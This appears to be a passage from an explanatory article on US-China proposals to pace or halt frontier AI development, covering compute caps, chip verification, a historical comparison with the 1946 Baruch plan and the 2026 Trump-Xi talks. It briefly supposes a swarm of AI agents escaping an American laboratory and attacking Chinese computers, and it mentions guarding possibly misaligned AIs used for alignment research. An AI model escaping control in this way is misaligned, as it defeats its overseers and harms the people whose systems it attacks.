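Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to openly racing for dominance. He says both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it first. Outsiders indeed couldn't tell the two apart until the leader stopped, and a rival government would be unwise to wait to find out.

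Stopping would also be difficult for a leader who meant to do it. China's lag has been as short as four months, so a company that wanted to be sure of staying ahead of China could pause for no longer than that. Its nearest competitor is probably another American company, which may be much closer. The leader would be most tempted to continue just when the plan requires it to stop. In AI Futures Project's scenario and policy proposal *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen and five co-authors say they don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk.

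Companies sometimes pause training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare. A company gives up much less by pausing briefly after a public scare than by holding back for several months with a competitor close behind.

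### Months or years?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and most of his November proposals concern American law. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Even if AI does much of the research, he doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence.

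Part of the disagreement is about how low the risk must be. An extra year might cut a 30 percent risk to 15 percent, which would "greatly reduce" it but leave it far from very small. Before trusting a method on systems more capable than any that exist, researchers would want to see it succeed on one generation after another. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt they propose only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, and they think even a five-year pause might be too short.

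If safety needs five years, a seven-month lead covers less than an eighth of that time. The United States could extend its lead by slowing China further, but export controls would have to work far better than they have so far. Lifland therefore concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. But arms control talks are slow. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, took about a year to negotiate, even though it built on earlier treaties. A pause of that length could use up the American lead before there was a deal. However, the United States could keep building data centres during the talks, and Beijing would know that American research could resume with more computing power than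 before.

### Plan A and Plan B

*AI 2040* tells the story of a deal that the two countries reach in 2029. Its authors call the deal Plan A. They recommend it and don't predict that it will happen. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains how it would work:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.
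2. Companies go on training and selling AI, but only in these data centres and below a shared ceiling on capability. From the early 2030s both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the ablest humans. They put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, under heavy guard in case the AIs are themselves misaligned.
4. Superintelligence comes only once people are very confident that it will be safe, which in the story is in 2040.

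Companies would also publish their research methods, but not their model weights. This would let everyone see dangerous work and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

Larsen and his colleagues think China would agree to the plan because it shares American worries about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. That is plausible as long as China is behind. But China being behind also makes the deal harder to sell in Washington, since the United States would be trading a lead for a tie. Larsen and his colleagues also expect the leading AI companies to oppose it strongly.

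Plan B is the fallback if China seemed determined to race no matter what the United States offered. American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing, while the government tried to slow China down to gain more time. Plan B is closer to Amodei's approach than Plan A is, but Lifland would turn to it only after serious negotiations had failed.

### A complete halt

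Scher and colleagues propose a stricter agreement, which would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations in total. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, used about four times that many. Companies could keep the models they have but not train new ones on that scale. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

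Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. Better methods have cut the number of calculations needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match the most capable model allowed at the start with fewer than 10²² calculations, and so without needing permission. To prevent this, inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the narrow set of research that leads towards superintelligence, much as governments restrict work on nuclear and chemical weapons.

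| | Plan A | Plan B | Agreement by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does China have to agree? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Progress in AI capability | Continues below a shared ceiling | As slow as possible without losing | Stops |
| The American lead | Gives way to a tie | The United States tries to keep it | The halt gives it up |
| How long | Until about 2040 | As long as the lead allows | Possibly decades |
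| Main weakness | More chips and better AI if the deal collapses | Little time for safety | Progress in secret or after a collapse |

The AI Futures Project calls the complete halt Plan S and has some sympathy for it, but its main worry is that treaties don't last. The United States and Russia kept strategic arms treaties in force for about three decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years. A halt that ended after ten years might leave the world where it started, perhaps during a worse crisis. Under Plan A, people would have spent those years using better AI to work on alignment.

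If Plan A collapsed, however, the countries would start racing again with far more capable AI and many more chips. The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could quickly reach them. If the deal ended, each owner would destroy its computers before the other side could seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports Larsen's view that the extra data centres are a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable and the mutual destruction would really happen. It is hard to be confident about the last condition, because a government on the verge of an AI race would have every reason to save its chips. Canada and Mongolia might also not want to host data centres that the superpowers could fight over.

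The choice between the plans depends largely on how useful and how safe the better AI would be. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGI could solve alignment quickly, or that anyone could trust it to try. If they are right, Plan A adds danger for little gain.

### What inspectors could count

Either agreement would need inspectors to find the chips, to learn what the chips are doing and to look for secret data centres.

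Counting chips in declared data centres is the easiest of these. Inspectors could begin now, with visits and security cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because a company won't want foreigners to read its code or its customers' data. Alexander expects suitable monitoring devices could be ready in one to two years. Leicht and Singer are more cautious and say the science of verification is still at an early stage. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research now would reduce the cost of inspections and the security worries about them, which would make later agreements more likely.

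A recent proposal for checking American companies shows how much room for cheating remains even at declared sites. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record what all its computing power is used for and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that a company under pressure could fool the basic method, for instance by labelling capability research as something else. They think further safeguards could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20 percent might really be using 26 percent.

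Secret sites are the greatest worry. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a very large data centre, but a smaller one could look like any other industrial building. The plans therefore rely on tracking chips from the few factories that make them. The AI Futures Project believes investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips by searching sales records.

If China had computing power equal to two million H100s and hid the remaining 1.5 percent, the hidden chips would equal 30,000 H100s. Running at half their top speed, they could do 10²⁴ calculations in about nine hours. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would need about two years to do the same work. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, spies and surprise inspections to find chips missing from the records, but they admit that nobody can predict how well this would work.

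Plan A expects China to cheat as much as it can and still argues that the deal would hold. It calculates that a secret project with 30,000 chips, 1.5 percent of China's total, would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. A rough check suggests this is reasonable. If the pace of research varied with the square root of computing power, the secret project would need about eight years to do what China's whole AI industry could do in one. If it varied in direct proportion, the project would need 67 years. Meanwhile, the open industry would keep advancing. Under a complete halt, the secret project's rivals would be standing still, so the same number of chips would be a greater threat.

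The estimate holds only if there is no sudden breakthrough in methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years of ordinary progress. Although Plan A discourages work on better algorithms, it would also give the secret project everything that open laboratories publish.

AI that does research makes an agreement to slow down harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that inspectors could keep track of banned research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. They warned that if AI could largely automate AI development, an agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this level of automation is close, if it hasn't already arrived. An agreement signed in 2027 would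 therefore need more intrusive inspections than the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would reach the frontier within a couple of years. They propose offering security and access to AI to countries that join, and threatening the others with sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Under Plan A, the rest of the world would get data centres and a share of the wealth from AI, but little say. Those countries could reasonably ask for more before accepting rules written by two rivals.

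### Who gives something up first?

The United States made an earlier attempt to trade a technological lead for international control in 1946, when it offered to give up its atomic bombs. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June, an international authority would control all dangerous work with atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would have free access everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working.

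Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out the controls. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors and given up their own bomb project while America still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anybody could check what the Soviets were building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

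The talks faced other obstacles besides the order of concessions. Stalin wanted a bomb, Moscow disliked losing its veto, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. But a deal on AI would face a similar dispute over who concedes first. Washington would want to inspect Chinese data centres before it gave up its lead. Beijing would want American companies to slow down, or export controls to end, before it let in inspectors who might be collecting targets for sabotage.

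The United States and China could reduce the problem by moving in steps. If each put a tenth of its chips under joint inspection every three months, neither would risk much if the other cheated in any one round. This is easier with chips than it was with bombs in 1946, because both sides already have plenty of chips and can take them back. The United States would be committing far more chips than China, though, since it has about ten times as much computing power. Neither side could take back information, either. If China revealed where its data centres were and the deal then fell through, the Americans would still know the locations.

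Scher and colleagues also suggest going in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent. They acknowledge that the political will for their full agreement doesn't exist.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda when President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The meeting produced the AI dialogue and the hotline for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The White House included the hotline in a written fact sheet, which Amodei welcomed.

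They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but didn't say what these would be. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

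So the firmest results are a place to talk and a way to report accidents. Neither government has promised the other to limit training, share information about its most advanced models or admit inspectors. The military promise would be among the hardest to check even if it were in writing. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, and someone inspecting a drone couldn't easily tell whether a person would approve its next strike.

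The hotline could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### How American calls to slow down look from Beijing

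Chinese officials have so far rejected pacing. The foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering", and the commerce ministry complained about American hegemony. That complaint is easy to understand, because Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep the export controls. From Beijing's side, this looks like an invitation to stay behind. Americans would probably refuse the same offer from a Chinese company.

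Singer thinks Beijing's position reflects the rivalry more than a settled view of AI, and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Chinese models are some months behind, so their developers may see the most alarming behaviour later than American developers do. If an incident like the one at Hugging Face happened in a Chinese laboratory, it might do more to change minds in Beijing than any American essay would.

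Chinese experts are more open to cooperation, though not necessarily to a slowdown. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. The two have also published reports on what each side means by its terms. CISS wants the two countries to work together on both developing and governing AI, which suggests it sees cooperation as a way to get more from AI as well as to make it safer.

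Plan A comes closer to what China might accept, because it offers equal terms. It would also let Chinese companies keep developing AI and give the Chinese government the right to inspect American data centres. No American administration has proposed anything like it. Trump had shown no interest in pacing by mid-September, and Leicht doubted that Congress would act in time. Beijing therefore can't yet know whether an American slowdown would come with an offer of equal terms or only with tighter export controls.
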